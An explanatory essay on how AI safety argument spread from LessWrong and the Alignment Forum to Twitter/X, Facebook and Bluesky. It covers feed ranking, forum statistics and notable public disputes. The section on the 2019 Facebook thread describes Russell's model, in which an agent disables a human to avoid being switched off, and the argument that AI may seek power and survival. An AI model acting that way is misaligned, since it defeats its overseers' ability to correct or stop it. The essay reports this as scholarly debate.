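# How AI safety debate moved from forums to Twitter/X, and how it later split across platforms

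## Where AI safety is argued online, and how each site decides who sees what

AI safety is work and argument on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control and human extinction. Researchers in the field write papers, but they also conduct a good deal of their argument in public posts on a handful of websites. The common account of those websites runs as follows. The argument grew up on blogs and on a forum called LessWrong. From the late 2010s much of it took place on Twitter. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, some researchers opened accounts on Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky, and the debate split. (Twitter took the name X in July 2023; the older name fits events before that month.)

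How accurate that account is depends on who left, who stayed and who still talks to whom. Working that out requires knowing how posts reach readers on each site, which varies a lot.

### The venues

The economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Its other main author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The blog was about errors in human reasoning, but AI came up often, and the two men debated it there at length in late 2008 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of the rationality community*). Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early 2009 as a community blog and filled it with his old posts. In a test notice that February, he wrote that he wanted to see, among other things, how threading and voting would affect the tone of the comments.

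Scott Alexander, a regular LessWrong writer, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013 and put most of his essays there. LessWrong declined and then recovered after a relaunch in late 2017, according to the EA Forum's short history of the site.

The LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 for researchers in alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The older EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Ryan Carey set up the forum, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later took it over and decided to rebuild it. The new version opened in November 2018 and uses LessWrong's code, so all three forums work in much the same way.

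The other sites are general-purpose networks on which AI researchers are a tiny minority. Twitter opened in 2006. Mastodon, which began in 2016, is a set of independently run servers whose users can follow one another. Meta, which owns Facebook, opened Threads in July 2023. Bluesky ran a private beta in 2023 and let everyone register from February 2024. Outsiders can only estimate how many active users each network has. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) roughly estimates that X and Threads each have hundreds of millions, Bluesky perhaps ten million, and Mastodon far fewer still.

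Suppose a researcher who is known in the field but not famous writes a 3,000-word objection to someone else's proposal for aligning AI systems. Who reads it depends partly on where she posts it.

### A forum with karma and threaded comments

On LessWrong, a moderator reviews a post before it can appear on the front page. According to LessWrong's FAQ, a post qualifies if it is relevant to the site's main interests, will still matter in a few years, and tries more to explain than to persuade. A technical objection should qualify, but a complaint about a company's actions last week would probably stay on the author's personal blog within the site. Front-page visitors see personal blog posts only if they choose to.

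Then members vote. The votes add up to the post's karma, the score that governs how visible it is, and votes from members with more karma count for more. The classic front page sorts posts by karma discounted for age, so a new post with few votes can sit above an old one with many, and every post eventually sinks. The first day matters a great deal, because if a few respected members like the objection that morning, it stays up long enough for others to find it. Moderators also pick about three posts a week for a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Over half of them typically open the email.

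Narrow technical arguments are at a disadvantage here because few readers feel able to judge them, so few vote. Posts about the community itself often stay visible longer because everyone has a view on the subject.

Anyone with an account can reply below a post at any length. Replies branch into threads, and each comment has its own karma score. Since 2022, comments have also had a separate agree/disagree score, so readers can upvote a good comment and still mark it as wrong. But moderators screen newcomers, and the site limits how often heavily downvoted users can contribute. Authors with more than 2,000 karma can also delete comments on their own front-page posts or ban people from commenting there.

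Cross-posting, or publishing the same text on more than one site, can bring it a second audience. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, with a separate karma score on each site, an arrangement in place since MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). Cross-posting in the other direction is restricted. In 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum without review, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. If our researcher is not one of them, she can submit the objection and wait up to three days for a decision while LessWrong readers already argue about it, or she can post it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it.

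A year later, the objection is still at the same URL with the whole argument attached. Readers can find it through her user page or an archive that sorts by score, and the site may also recommend it to them. By default, logged-in users now see a list in which half the posts come from the old karma-and-age formula and half from a recommendation engine, according to LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. An early version of the engine raised the click rate by 20 to 30 percent, but the developers found that it did so by showing posts with the most clickbait-like titles. They then made it draw half its picks from posts more than a year old and only a fifth from the last 30 days, and accepted the resulting drop in clicks.

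### A follower network with quote posts

Mastodon has the simplest system. Users follow accounts on any server and see those accounts' posts in chronological order, as Mastodon advertises on its home page. Twitter also showed posts chronologically for roughly its first decade. X and Bluesky still offer a feed of followed accounts alongside their other feeds.

Bluesky limits posts to 300 characters, so a 3,000-word essay, at about 18,000 characters, would take a chain of sixty posts. Most authors instead publish the essay elsewhere and post a link with a two-sentence summary, and many of the people who react will have read only the summary.

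A post goes to its author's followers, though in practice only those who look within a few hours see it. It reaches other people only if someone shares it or responds. *Who Belongs Together?* (Adleyba and Varol, 2026) distinguishes between the ways of doing this. A repost shares the post without comment. A reply is attached to the post inside the thread. A quote post shares the post with the commenter's followers, along with the commenter's own words.

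The quote post matters most for an argument. Suppose our researcher has 2,000 followers, and a critic with 80,000 quotes her link with the words "this gets it backwards". Up to 80,000 people now see her objection beneath the critic's verdict on it, and their replies gather under the critic's post. Her own followers may see none of this, and she may have to choose between defending herself in front of a hostile crowd and leaving the verdict unanswered. On LessWrong, the critic would have had to reply underneath her text, where readers could check the criticism against what she wrote.

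A year later, the link is still on her profile, far down the page. Someone who already knows roughly what to look for can find it with a keyword search. But no single page shows the objection, the replies and the critic's thread together, and if the critic closes his account, his side of the exchange disappears too.

A short post can start a good conversation that doesn't belong under any essay. The developer who introduced LessWrong's own feed in 2025 observed that some conversations need only a paragraph or two to begin, and said they happen on Twitter, "sometimes well".

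### A ranked feed

A ranked feed orders posts by what the platform predicts a given user will react to. X published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The feed draws candidate posts from two pools, the accounts a user follows and the whole of the rest of the site. A model based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. X's own description gives the final score as a weighted combination of those probabilities:

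score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weight Twitter gives each kind of response to a post determines what kind of post does well. Blocks and reports carry negative weights. In the code Twitter released in March 2023, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for as much as 27 retweets, according to a face-value reading quoted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University.

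This example uses invented probabilities. For a reader who dislikes AI safety arguments, the model predicts a 2% chance of a like on our researcher's link, 0.5% of a retweet and 2% of a reply. With the 2023 weights, the link scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.54, or about 0.56. A friend's cheerful announcement has a 20% chance of a like, 3% of a retweet and 0.2% of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.054, or about 0.18. The link scores three times as high because the reader is more likely to argue with it. The real system had many more terms, and the 2023 weights are out of date, but the 2026 code still adds up predicted reactions.

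An objection posted to the feed may miss followers who would have read it quietly and reach strangers who will argue about it, nearly all of whom can reply. After a year, the feed will no longer show it because a filter removes posts beyond a certain age, so readers have to find it through the author's profile, search or old links.

Each user of a ranked feed sees a different selection of posts, so nobody in a debate can assume that others in the field have seen a given objection. LessWrong's developers kept half of their list on the old formula partly so that everyone would get the same recent posts and could treat them as common knowledge.

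### Carrying an audience from one site to another

Users who join any of these networks can't bring their followers with them from a rival. Since June 2024, Bluesky has offered starter packs, which are shareable lists that let newcomers follow many accounts in one step. Adleyba and Varol studied 2,718 packs that people had used. The median pack held 59 accounts, and all but five packs included their creator. They cite earlier work by Balduf and colleagues, which found that packs produced up to 43 percent of all new follows on the busiest days and that the accounts in them gained followers. The creator of the first popular AI safety pack therefore has a large influence on whose posts later newcomers see.

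A shared blocklist does the reverse. One user compiles a list of accounts, others subscribe to it, and the subscribers and the listed accounts stop seeing each other. Our researcher might be listed because of her employer, which would hide her posts from subscribers who have never read them. Blocking in general is routine on Bluesky, where users did it 1.8 million times in one week of November 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026).

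Many people avoid choosing between platforms by multi-homing, which means keeping accounts on several. This takes time, and a person may post on all of them but read and reply on only one.

To study who sees whose posts, researchers draw a follow network, a map of which accounts follow which. Follows can be one-way, so if a student follows a professor, the professor's posts reach the student, but the student's posts may not reach the professor. The map is a good guide to who sees what on Mastodon but a weaker one on X, where the ranked feed adds posts from strangers and may leave out posts from followed accounts.

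Such maps can also make similarity look like influence. Similar people tend to be linked to each other, which is called homophily. If two friends in the same laboratory both open Bluesky accounts in the same week, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have disliked the same change at X, and the follow network looks the same either way.

### Who is arguing

AI safety researchers work on preventing the severe harms described at the start. They work at universities, non-profit institutes and companies; in 2021 the Alignment Forum listed OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and academic centres among its members' institutions. AI ethics researchers, who are mostly different people, study present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. Academic machine-learning researchers build and analyse AI methods, and many belong to neither group. The staff of AI companies include safety researchers,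 engineers, and executives with products to defend. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that formed on Twitter, want AI developed as fast as possible.

Much of the best data on who left Twitter covers academics of every discipline, so it may not explain why AI safety researchers left. A historian's reasons for leaving may differ from those of an alignment researcher whose critics, colleagues and possible employers all post on X.

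### Dates, and three meanings of "migration"

- **November 2006:** Overcoming Bias starts.
- **February–March 2009:** LessWrong opens.
- **February 2013:** Slate Star Codex starts.
- **September 2017:** LessWrong 2.0 enters open beta.
- **October–November 2018:** the Alignment Forum and the rebuilt EA Forum open.
- **October 2022:** Musk buys Twitter, and Mastodon grows sharply.
- **July 2023:** Twitter becomes X; Threads opens.
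- **February 2024:** Bluesky opens to the public.
- **November 2024:** many users go from X to Bluesky after the US election.
- **October 2026:** some technology writers are back on X, as a passage quoted by Birchler (2026), in *Why does this chart just go down?*, describes.

People call several of these events migrations, which can mean that users stop using their old accounts, that they join a second site and keep using the first, or that the new site attracts people who never took part on the old one. Studies that count "transitions", meaning new accounts that users open on another platform whether or not they give up the old one, combine the first two cases.

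Account totals don't distinguish the three and are a poor measure of use. Bluesky had 48.0 million accounts on 2 December 2026, nearly twice as many as two years before, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*. But only 2.7 million were active in a week of mid-November. The app's estimated monthly users fell from 22.1 million in late 2024 to 10.7 million in spring 2026, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. Mastodon's use had declined earlier. It gained over two million active users in the month after Musk bought Twitter but was down to about 1.1 million by the next summer, according to figures quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Mastodon 5*.

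The three meanings have different consequences for the AI safety debate. If our researcher leaves X, her critics there stop seeing her posts unless they move too. If she joins Bluesky but stays on X, the old argument can continue. If Bluesky fills up with people who never argued with her on Twitter, she loses nobody, but a second conversation about AI begins that she may not be in.

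## What LessWrong's own records show about leaving and returning

Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013 and hit bottom in 2016 and 2017, according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*. People were returning to the forum by the late 2010s, when much of the argument about AI is supposed to have moved to Twitter, so the forum's decline came too early to match that move.

### The fall, 2011 to 2017

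Members noticed the decline while it was happening. In 2014 one of them charted several years of posts to the site's discussion section in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*. The number of posts and the total karma members gave each month had both been falling since 2011, while the average karma per post had stayed about level. The author guessed that visits had also fallen, but more slowly than participation.

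Traffic records fit that guess. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* reports that Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million pageviews in that period, or about 18,000 a day, with a general decline from early 2012. One reader thought the charts showed that commenting had fallen below its 2010 level but pageviews had not.

By the end of 2015, some members wanted to close LessWrong. Vaniver's *LessWrong 2.0* (2015) quoted another member who had counted only seven people with more than 100 karma from the previous 30 days, and found that 58 karma was enough for the top fifteen. Scott Alexander had written on his Tumblr that the remaining users were "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits". Vaniver asked prominent writers who had left whether they would return if everyone did so at once. Those who answered were sorry that the site had faded, and often had something they could publish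 there. Vaniver still leaned towards shutting down posts and comments and keeping the site as an archive.

These figures describe a general forum about reasoning, so they are a poor guide to the AI safety debate. None of the twenty most viewed posts of the period has AI in its title. The most viewed, "Don't Get Offended", had a score of only 32 but 681,000 pageviews, apparently because it ranked high in Google searches for that phrase. "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination" came second and third.

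### Why people stopped posting

The usual explanation is that the main writers left. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, MIRI gained enough supporters around 2013 for Yudkowsky to work on AI research instead of building a community. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, did most of its work offline. Other writers started blogs, where they didn't have to ask whether a subject was acceptable. According to the EA Forum's history, Yudkowsky instead turned mainly to fan fiction.

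Vaniver compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which has done its job once the payload is high enough. The comparison has some merit, but posts had been falling since 2011, so departures in 2013 could at most have deepened a decline already under way.

Other members blamed the culture. In the comments under the 2014 charts, one said that commenting had once been "cooperative mutual discovery" but had come to feel like defending a viewpoint. In another comment, a member recalled that people had always nitpicked bluntly, but had cared more about getting the right answer than about winning. A member replying to Vaniver remembered one user who downvoted everyone he disagreed with, until each political debate became a debate about downvoting. The site disabled downvotes on 1 December 2016, according to Timelines Wiki.

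All of this is hard to test against the numbers. The 2014 charts show steady average karma, but they can't rule out a harsher climate because they exclude every post with a score of zero or less, which are the posts that hostile voting would have produced.

Vaniver's own post put more weight on a shortage of things to say. The founders had covered the basics of rationality by about 2012, and members were unsure what belonged on the site after that, or in which section. One member who replied had a list of half-finished post ideas but had stopped writing them up. The member said it was easier to raise them at a party or with housemates than to write an essay and have strangers judge whether it was in the right place. The software was also a problem, since nobody had added features in years and the site had adapted badly to mobile phones.

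Another possible explanation is competition from social media. *Data analysis of LW* (2019), by a member of the site's later team, tentatively suggests that people had once used LessWrong for some of the things they now did on Facebook. The median post on the old site was about 500 words long, and in its discussion section only about 300. After the relaunch the median was about 1,000, almost the same as in the old section for polished essays. Unlike the other explanations, a move to Facebook would explain why long essays came back after 2017 but short exchanges mostly didn't. However, this is an inference from word counts, and nobody asked the users themselves.

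### Where they went

People who left LessWrong went to several platforms, and Twitter was probably not the main one. One member complained to Vaniver about having to follow Yudkowsky, Alexander and others across "personal blogs, FB, Reddit and tumblr". A wiki page on the Alignment Forum lists where the scattered community can be found, including Twitter, Tumblr, and chat rooms on Discord, Slack and IRC. It has no list for Facebook and only points to Yudkowsky, who wrote there for years.

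Some people went to Twitter early. A 2014 comment describes a man who had written some of the site's most upvoted posts but had since deleted his account. He now talked to other members on Twitter and had become involved in neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy. The same comment mentions private mailing lists, businesses and shared houses in the San Francisco Bay Area, where members who had met at CFAR workshops no longer needed a website to talk to each other.

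Of the places LessWrong users moved to, Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, has the best figures. Its comments per post rose sharply in 2014 and 2015 and peaked in April 2016, when LessWrong was near its lowest point. They then settled at around 400 to 600, according to *Your Review*, a study of the commenters that Alexander published on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. About half of the posts were open threads, in which readers choose the subject. The study doesn't match commenters to LessWrong accounts, so many of them may have been new. Still, a large public conversation was growing on a blog with close ties to the forum, without relying on Twitter or a ranked feed.

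In late 2016, a member's essay, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, described what was lost when the discussion scattered. No site remained where enough upvotes would guarantee that people read a text and responded to it, or where others would object if its author later ignored their evidence. Without such a site, the essay argued, people publish separate statements that never develop into arguments and replies.

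### The relaunch and the Alignment Forum

In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong and moved it to new software. *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019) describes them as the site's first full-time developers. They also asked to publish Yudkowsky's new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site to attract readers at the start. The software, the staff and the best-known writer all arrived within a few weeks, so the recovery can't show which explanation of the decline was right.

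According to *Data analysis of LW*, the number of people posting each month had recovered to about 75 percent of its old level by 2019. More new users were voting and reading each month than at any time in the site's history, although some were old members with new accounts. Commenting remained far below historical levels. The median user visited on two or three days a month, compared with four or five before 2014.

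Replying to the graphs in *History of LessWrong* (2018), a user who had known the old site remembered days with hundreds of comments, when keeping up required a home-made script. The user found it strange that posts on AI alignment now drew so few comments, when posts on decision theory had once drawn many and far more people must now be working on alignment. Someone on the site's team replied that part of the gap was due to Alexander, whose enormous comment threads were now on his own blog. The median post was, if anything, getting slightly more comments than before the relaunch.

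AI safety discussion itself mainly moved onto the forum in these years. Habryka (2024) wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn the field from public writing, if it was possible at all. Most of the knowledge passed through conversations with a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The LessWrong team set up the Alignment Forum in 2018 to get those ideas into writing, and Habryka estimates that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough. Christiano had his own alignment blog but published "What Failure Looks Like", one of his most influential essays, only on the new forum.

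Habryka was asking for donations and chose whom to quote, but the statements are fairly specific. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2021 that LessWrong had greatly increased the amount of AI safety discussion and made it more open and less polished. Much of the public argument of the 2020s therefore grew out of private conversations and was never on the old forum.

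### Growth after 2017, and the arrival of AI

According to Habryka, activity in 2024 was four to five times its 2017 level on almost every measure, and about twice the old site's peak. He also estimated that the site had gained roughly 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments, with about 50 million words in the posts and another 50 million in the comments. The comment count looks too low, because it implies an average of 500 words per comment. The average is 106 words in *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of the site's public posts and comments up to May 2026. At that length, 50 million words would be about 470,000 comments.

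Members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, according to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*. That is about double the yearly average in the 2026 copy, which holds 45,933 posts from nearly two decades, including those carried over from Overcoming Bias.

AI accounts for a lot of the growth. In 2021 none of the site's core topics made up more than 30 percent of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts jumped while the other topics stayed level, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the site's team. The post attributes this to two very pessimistic essays by Yudkowsky, the release of the AI models PaLM and DALL-E 2, and training programmes that had begun to produce full-time safety researchers. The explanation doesn't include changes at Twitter, which Musk had not yet finished buying. AI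 was still prominent in 2025, when more than half of the 49 highest-scoring posts had titles about it.

Many measures peaked in 2023. Habryka attributed the peak to ChatGPT, one of the same Yudkowsky essays, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. He blamed part of the later drop on the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded effective altruist causes. Usage reached a new record in 2025, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 percent more sessions and views.

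LessWrong grew while AI debate was spreading on Twitter, and it was larger still after some researchers began opening accounts on other platforms. ChatGPT came out about a month after Musk bought Twitter and would have brought people to a forum about AI whoever owned Twitter, so the later growth should not be attributed to people leaving Twitter because of him.

Growth also put some people off. One commenter in 2022 found there were too many AI posts to read them all, so read almost none and visited less often. Few authors explained how their argument related to earlier work, so it took too long to find out whether a post said anything new. Another reader, who wasn't technical, had hidden the AI tag because the subject caused them severe anxiety. By April 2023 the moderators were planning stricter standards. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* explained that this was because many newcomers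 seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the forum's norms of argument.

Some of the recent activity has little to do with debate. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon wrote that about thirty new users were in the queue each morning and that moderators rejected more than half of them for submitting text written by a language model. A colleague's table gave a lower number, which was also rising. Rejected posts are not counted in the public totals, but the people who submit them still visit the site and open accounts. In November 2025 a writing residency required its 41 participants to publish every day, and they produced 212 of that month's 748 posts.

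### Readers, lurkers and arguments held elsewhere

Only 22,139 accounts have ever commented on the posts in the 2026 copy, and 6,581 have written a post. Habryka counted about 20 million additional visitors between 2017 and 2024. Web statistics count some people more than once, such as on their phone and again on their laptop, but clearly very few LessWrong readers ever write there. In 2019, pageviews from people who weren't logged in outnumbered those from members by more than ten to one. Someone who reads every important post on the forum but argues about it only on Twitter would not appear in the counts of posts and comments.

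The 2019 analysis found that many of the most significant past contributors who had "left" LessWrong still logged in and read it, even though they posted and commented far less.

Visits don't measure current debate very well either, because most of the site's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. The median post in the 2026 copy has four comments and a quarter of posts have none, but even a post without comments may have started a fierce argument on X, in a group chat or at an AI company, and the forum's database wouldn't record it.

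### What passes between the forum and X

LessWrong's Quick Takes, originally called shortform, are short, tweet-like posts that members can publish without a title or a finished argument. The 2026 copy omits them, so its totals miss some of the forum's fastest conversation. One regular reader thought that most of the interesting discussion in September 2025 was happening in Quick Takes, and that it moved back to full posts when the residency began.

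Longer texts often appear on two sites. About 12 percent of all the posts in the copy link to a page on another site. Among the top posts of 2025, 14 of the 49 do, including four that link to Substack newsletters and two that link to X. One of the posts that link to X is a 29-minute story about how an AI takeover might happen, which drew 142 comments on LessWrong. Replies on X don't appear on LessWrong unless somebody copies them, so readers on each site can believe they have seen the whole discussion.

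Zvi Mowshowitz does a good deal of that copying. He writes a long weekly digest of AI news on his own blog and cross-posts it to LessWrong. In it he quotes X posts by researchers, company staff and critics, often at length, and adds his replies between them. He is the forum's second most prolific author, with 989 posts of all kinds to Yudkowsky's 1,048. A forum member with no X account can follow many of the week's arguments this way, though only the ones he selects. A comment under the digest won't reach the person he quoted unless that person also reads LessWrong.

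Material also spreads outward from LessWrong. The expression "p(doom)", meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, began in LessWrong comments. By late 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was answering a question about hers in an exchange that circulated on X. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, people looking for an explanation widely linked to LessWrong comments by the essayist Gwern, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

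## Arguments on Facebook and Twitter, 2014 to 2023

Dated public exchanges are the best record of when AI safety researchers began arguing with people outside their own forums. Some of the most substantial took place on Facebook, and several of the loudest on Twitter didn't involve safety researchers. This record is biased, because people are more likely to copy and remember exchanges with well-known or angry participants than polite replies that changed someone's mind.

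### Musk's warnings and the GPT-2 dispute

On 2 August 2014, Elon Musk used Twitter to recommend *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that outthink people, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The next day he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Bostrom had written for Overcoming Bias and drew on Yudkowsky's work, so Musk was bringing an idea from the blogs to a far larger public. His posts were announcements, and the detailed argument about the book took place elsewhere, such as in a weekly reading group that LessWrong ran from that September.

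Musk later disagreed publicly with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, across two platforms, though neither gave a reason that the other could have tested. In July 2017, while taking questions in a live Facebook video, Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

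The dispute over the language model GPT-2 had more substance. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce deceptive text. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, told OpenAI on Twitter that it was spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of modern neural networks, joked that every new human might also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. OpenAI's policy staff defended the decision on Twitter, and two of them soon joined Anandkumar and others in a recorded panel discussion.

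In this exchange, a company's policy staff and academic machine-learning researchers mostly discussed misuse and openness, and hardly discussed loss of control. Still, people who had never had to decide whether to withhold a model because of what it could do now faced that question, which had previously mattered mainly to safety researchers.

At least one person, Connor Leahy, changed his mind. The public row had drawn in Leahy, a student in Munich, who announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it. Conversations with people at OpenAI and a researcher from MIRI persuaded him not to, and he explained why in an essay that a member then shared on LessWrong. OpenAI released the full model that November.

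### The Facebook thread of October 2019

The most careful exchange of the period began on LeCun's Facebook page, under a link to a *Scientific American* article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that LeCun had never addressed the main reason for worrying, which is that a machine might seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power and survival are useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

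Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, used a small mathematical model to show that an agent could disable a human even if nobody had given it hatred or a survival instinct. In the model, the agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. A human will switch it off on the way with probability p, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the human. If the agent leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, so it presses the button whenever p is above zero.

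LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. In Russell's model, that means adding a penalty, h, for harming the human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − h, and the agent leaves the human alone if h is larger than p. LeCun also said that if something went wrong, people could add new terms to the objective, attack the machine physically, or build a second machine solely to stop the first.

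The penalty works in the model, which has one button that everyone knows about. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied that a real machine would need more such caveats than anyone could write down. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance, and wanted machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

In the thread, Russell answered Zador with a sarcastic remark about two plus two, and LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in a magazine. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, then summarised both positions and asked whether people could solve the problem of mismatched values reliably enough. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving it, but that Russell was not.

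After that, the participants answered each other's arguments more closely. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. LeCun called the story unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. He thought they agreed, among other things, that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. The remaining question was whether anyone might accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio added that as systems gain power, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

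Nobody conceded, but the disagreement was much narrower by the end. It helped that the site set no tight length limit, that a participant respected by both sides kept restating the question, and that most of those involved were established researchers who could expect to meet again.

Ben Pace of the LessWrong team copied the discussion to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One grateful reader called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have come across the debate without the copy. Nearly forty later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to the copy, the latest from January 2023. One, from December 2019, analyses when agents in models like Russell's seek power. A member who reviewed the debate a year or so after it took place saw little sign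 that anyone had changed their mind and warned that the confused argument could disorient a newcomer.

### LeCun, Gebru and Google, 2020

The next two disputes were about AI ethics. In June 2020 a program that sharpens blurry photographs turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun explained on Twitter that the system had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team for ethical AI, replied that she was tired of this framing. She wrote that the harms of machine learning could not be reduced to biased data, and that scholars had explained this many times.

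LeCun's claim was reasonable as a statement about one program. Gebru objected to what it left out, such as who builds these systems, what they use them for and who is harmed by their errors. The two positions are compatible, but LeCun replied with a long thread explaining his view of bias to Gebru, who studied it professionally, and many researchers took that as proof of her complaint. Others attacked her. Within a week people were arguing about who had disrespected whom. On 28 June LeCun asked everyone to stop attacking Gebru and each other, and announced that this was his last substantial post on Twitter, though he soon returned.

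On the night of 2 December 2020, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. The company said she had offered to resign and it had accepted. The conflict began over a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training text and people's tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest letter, and the dispute made the paper far better known.

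Gebru used Twitter to tell her side before her employer had told its own. The dispute was between ethics researchers and a company, and safety researchers did not play a large part in it. Neither of the two disputes of 2020 seems to have led to anything on the alignment forums like the copy of the 2019 thread. A similar post would have given forum members a reason to read Gebru's arguments in full. Machine-learning researchers did discuss both disputes at length on Reddit.

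### LeCun and Yudkowsky, April 2023

By spring 2023 ChatGPT had made AI risk a popular subject. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that the pause was far too little. LeCun opposed both. In late April he and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter, and others joined in.

LeCun began by telling Yudkowsky to stop his scaremongering, which he said was already hurting people and might get someone killed. Yudkowsky replied that anyone pushing AI beyond human intelligence was risking lives, and that LeCun could at least admit his assumptions were open to debate. LeCun answered that Yudkowsky was accusing people of a future genocide on ridiculous grounds, and that readers might become depressed or violent.

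Another user brought up a podcast in which Yudkowsky was asked for advice to high school students and told them not to expect long lives. LeCun said that one such student had written to him after falling into a deep depression. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun worked for Facebook, which had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. He granted that this could not justify his own conduct, but argued that if an asteroid is falling, the risk of depressing teenagers is no reason to keep quiet about it. LeCun replied that scaremongering about an asteroid that doesn't exist depresses people for no reason.

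At this point the two men had nothing left to settle about teenagers, because whether the warnings did needless harm depended on whether the danger was real, and both knew they disagreed about that.

LeCun compared the danger of AI to that of corporations, which he argued are already superhuman and are kept in line by law. Yudkowsky disputed that corporations are superhuman. A crowd of Meta employees with spears would beat one defender with a spear, he argued, but thinking doesn't add up in the same way. The chess champion Garry Kasparov had once beaten a huge team of players who chose their moves together. Yudkowsky was also not sure that all of Meta's staff combined exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. If he is right, governments' ability to regulate companies is little evidence that they could control a machine that outthinks everyone.

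That was the best moment of the exchange. The most careful replies, about what large groups of people can and can't do, came on LessWrong, where a member had copied the posts within days because nobody else seemed to be preserving them. One commenter objected that chess allows only one move at a time, whereas in most economic work more people can do more things. Another thought that both were right about different tasks. A company can do many things in parallel, but adding staff doesn't make it proportionally better at finding a clever legal loophole, which is closer to what a deceptive AI would do.

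LeCun had told Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, that at worst, people would fail to make such systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. The member who copied the exchange took LeCun to mean there was no risk. Another commenter thought it important to distinguish "there is no threat" from "we will see the threat and stop". Anyone who believes the second should want tests that detect danger and institutions able to halt a project. The disagreement would then be about how much warning people will get, and whether companies like Meta would stop.

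LeCun and Yudkowsky could have argued about that at length, but it was spread across LeCun's replies to different people, and no one in the exchange put the pieces together as Bengio had in 2019. Twitter did let Yudkowsky, who has no university post or degree, challenge LeCun directly and get an answer the same day, which probably no academic venue would have done. But both men were also writing for their followers, and it took fewer words to make an accusation than to explain how companies fail.

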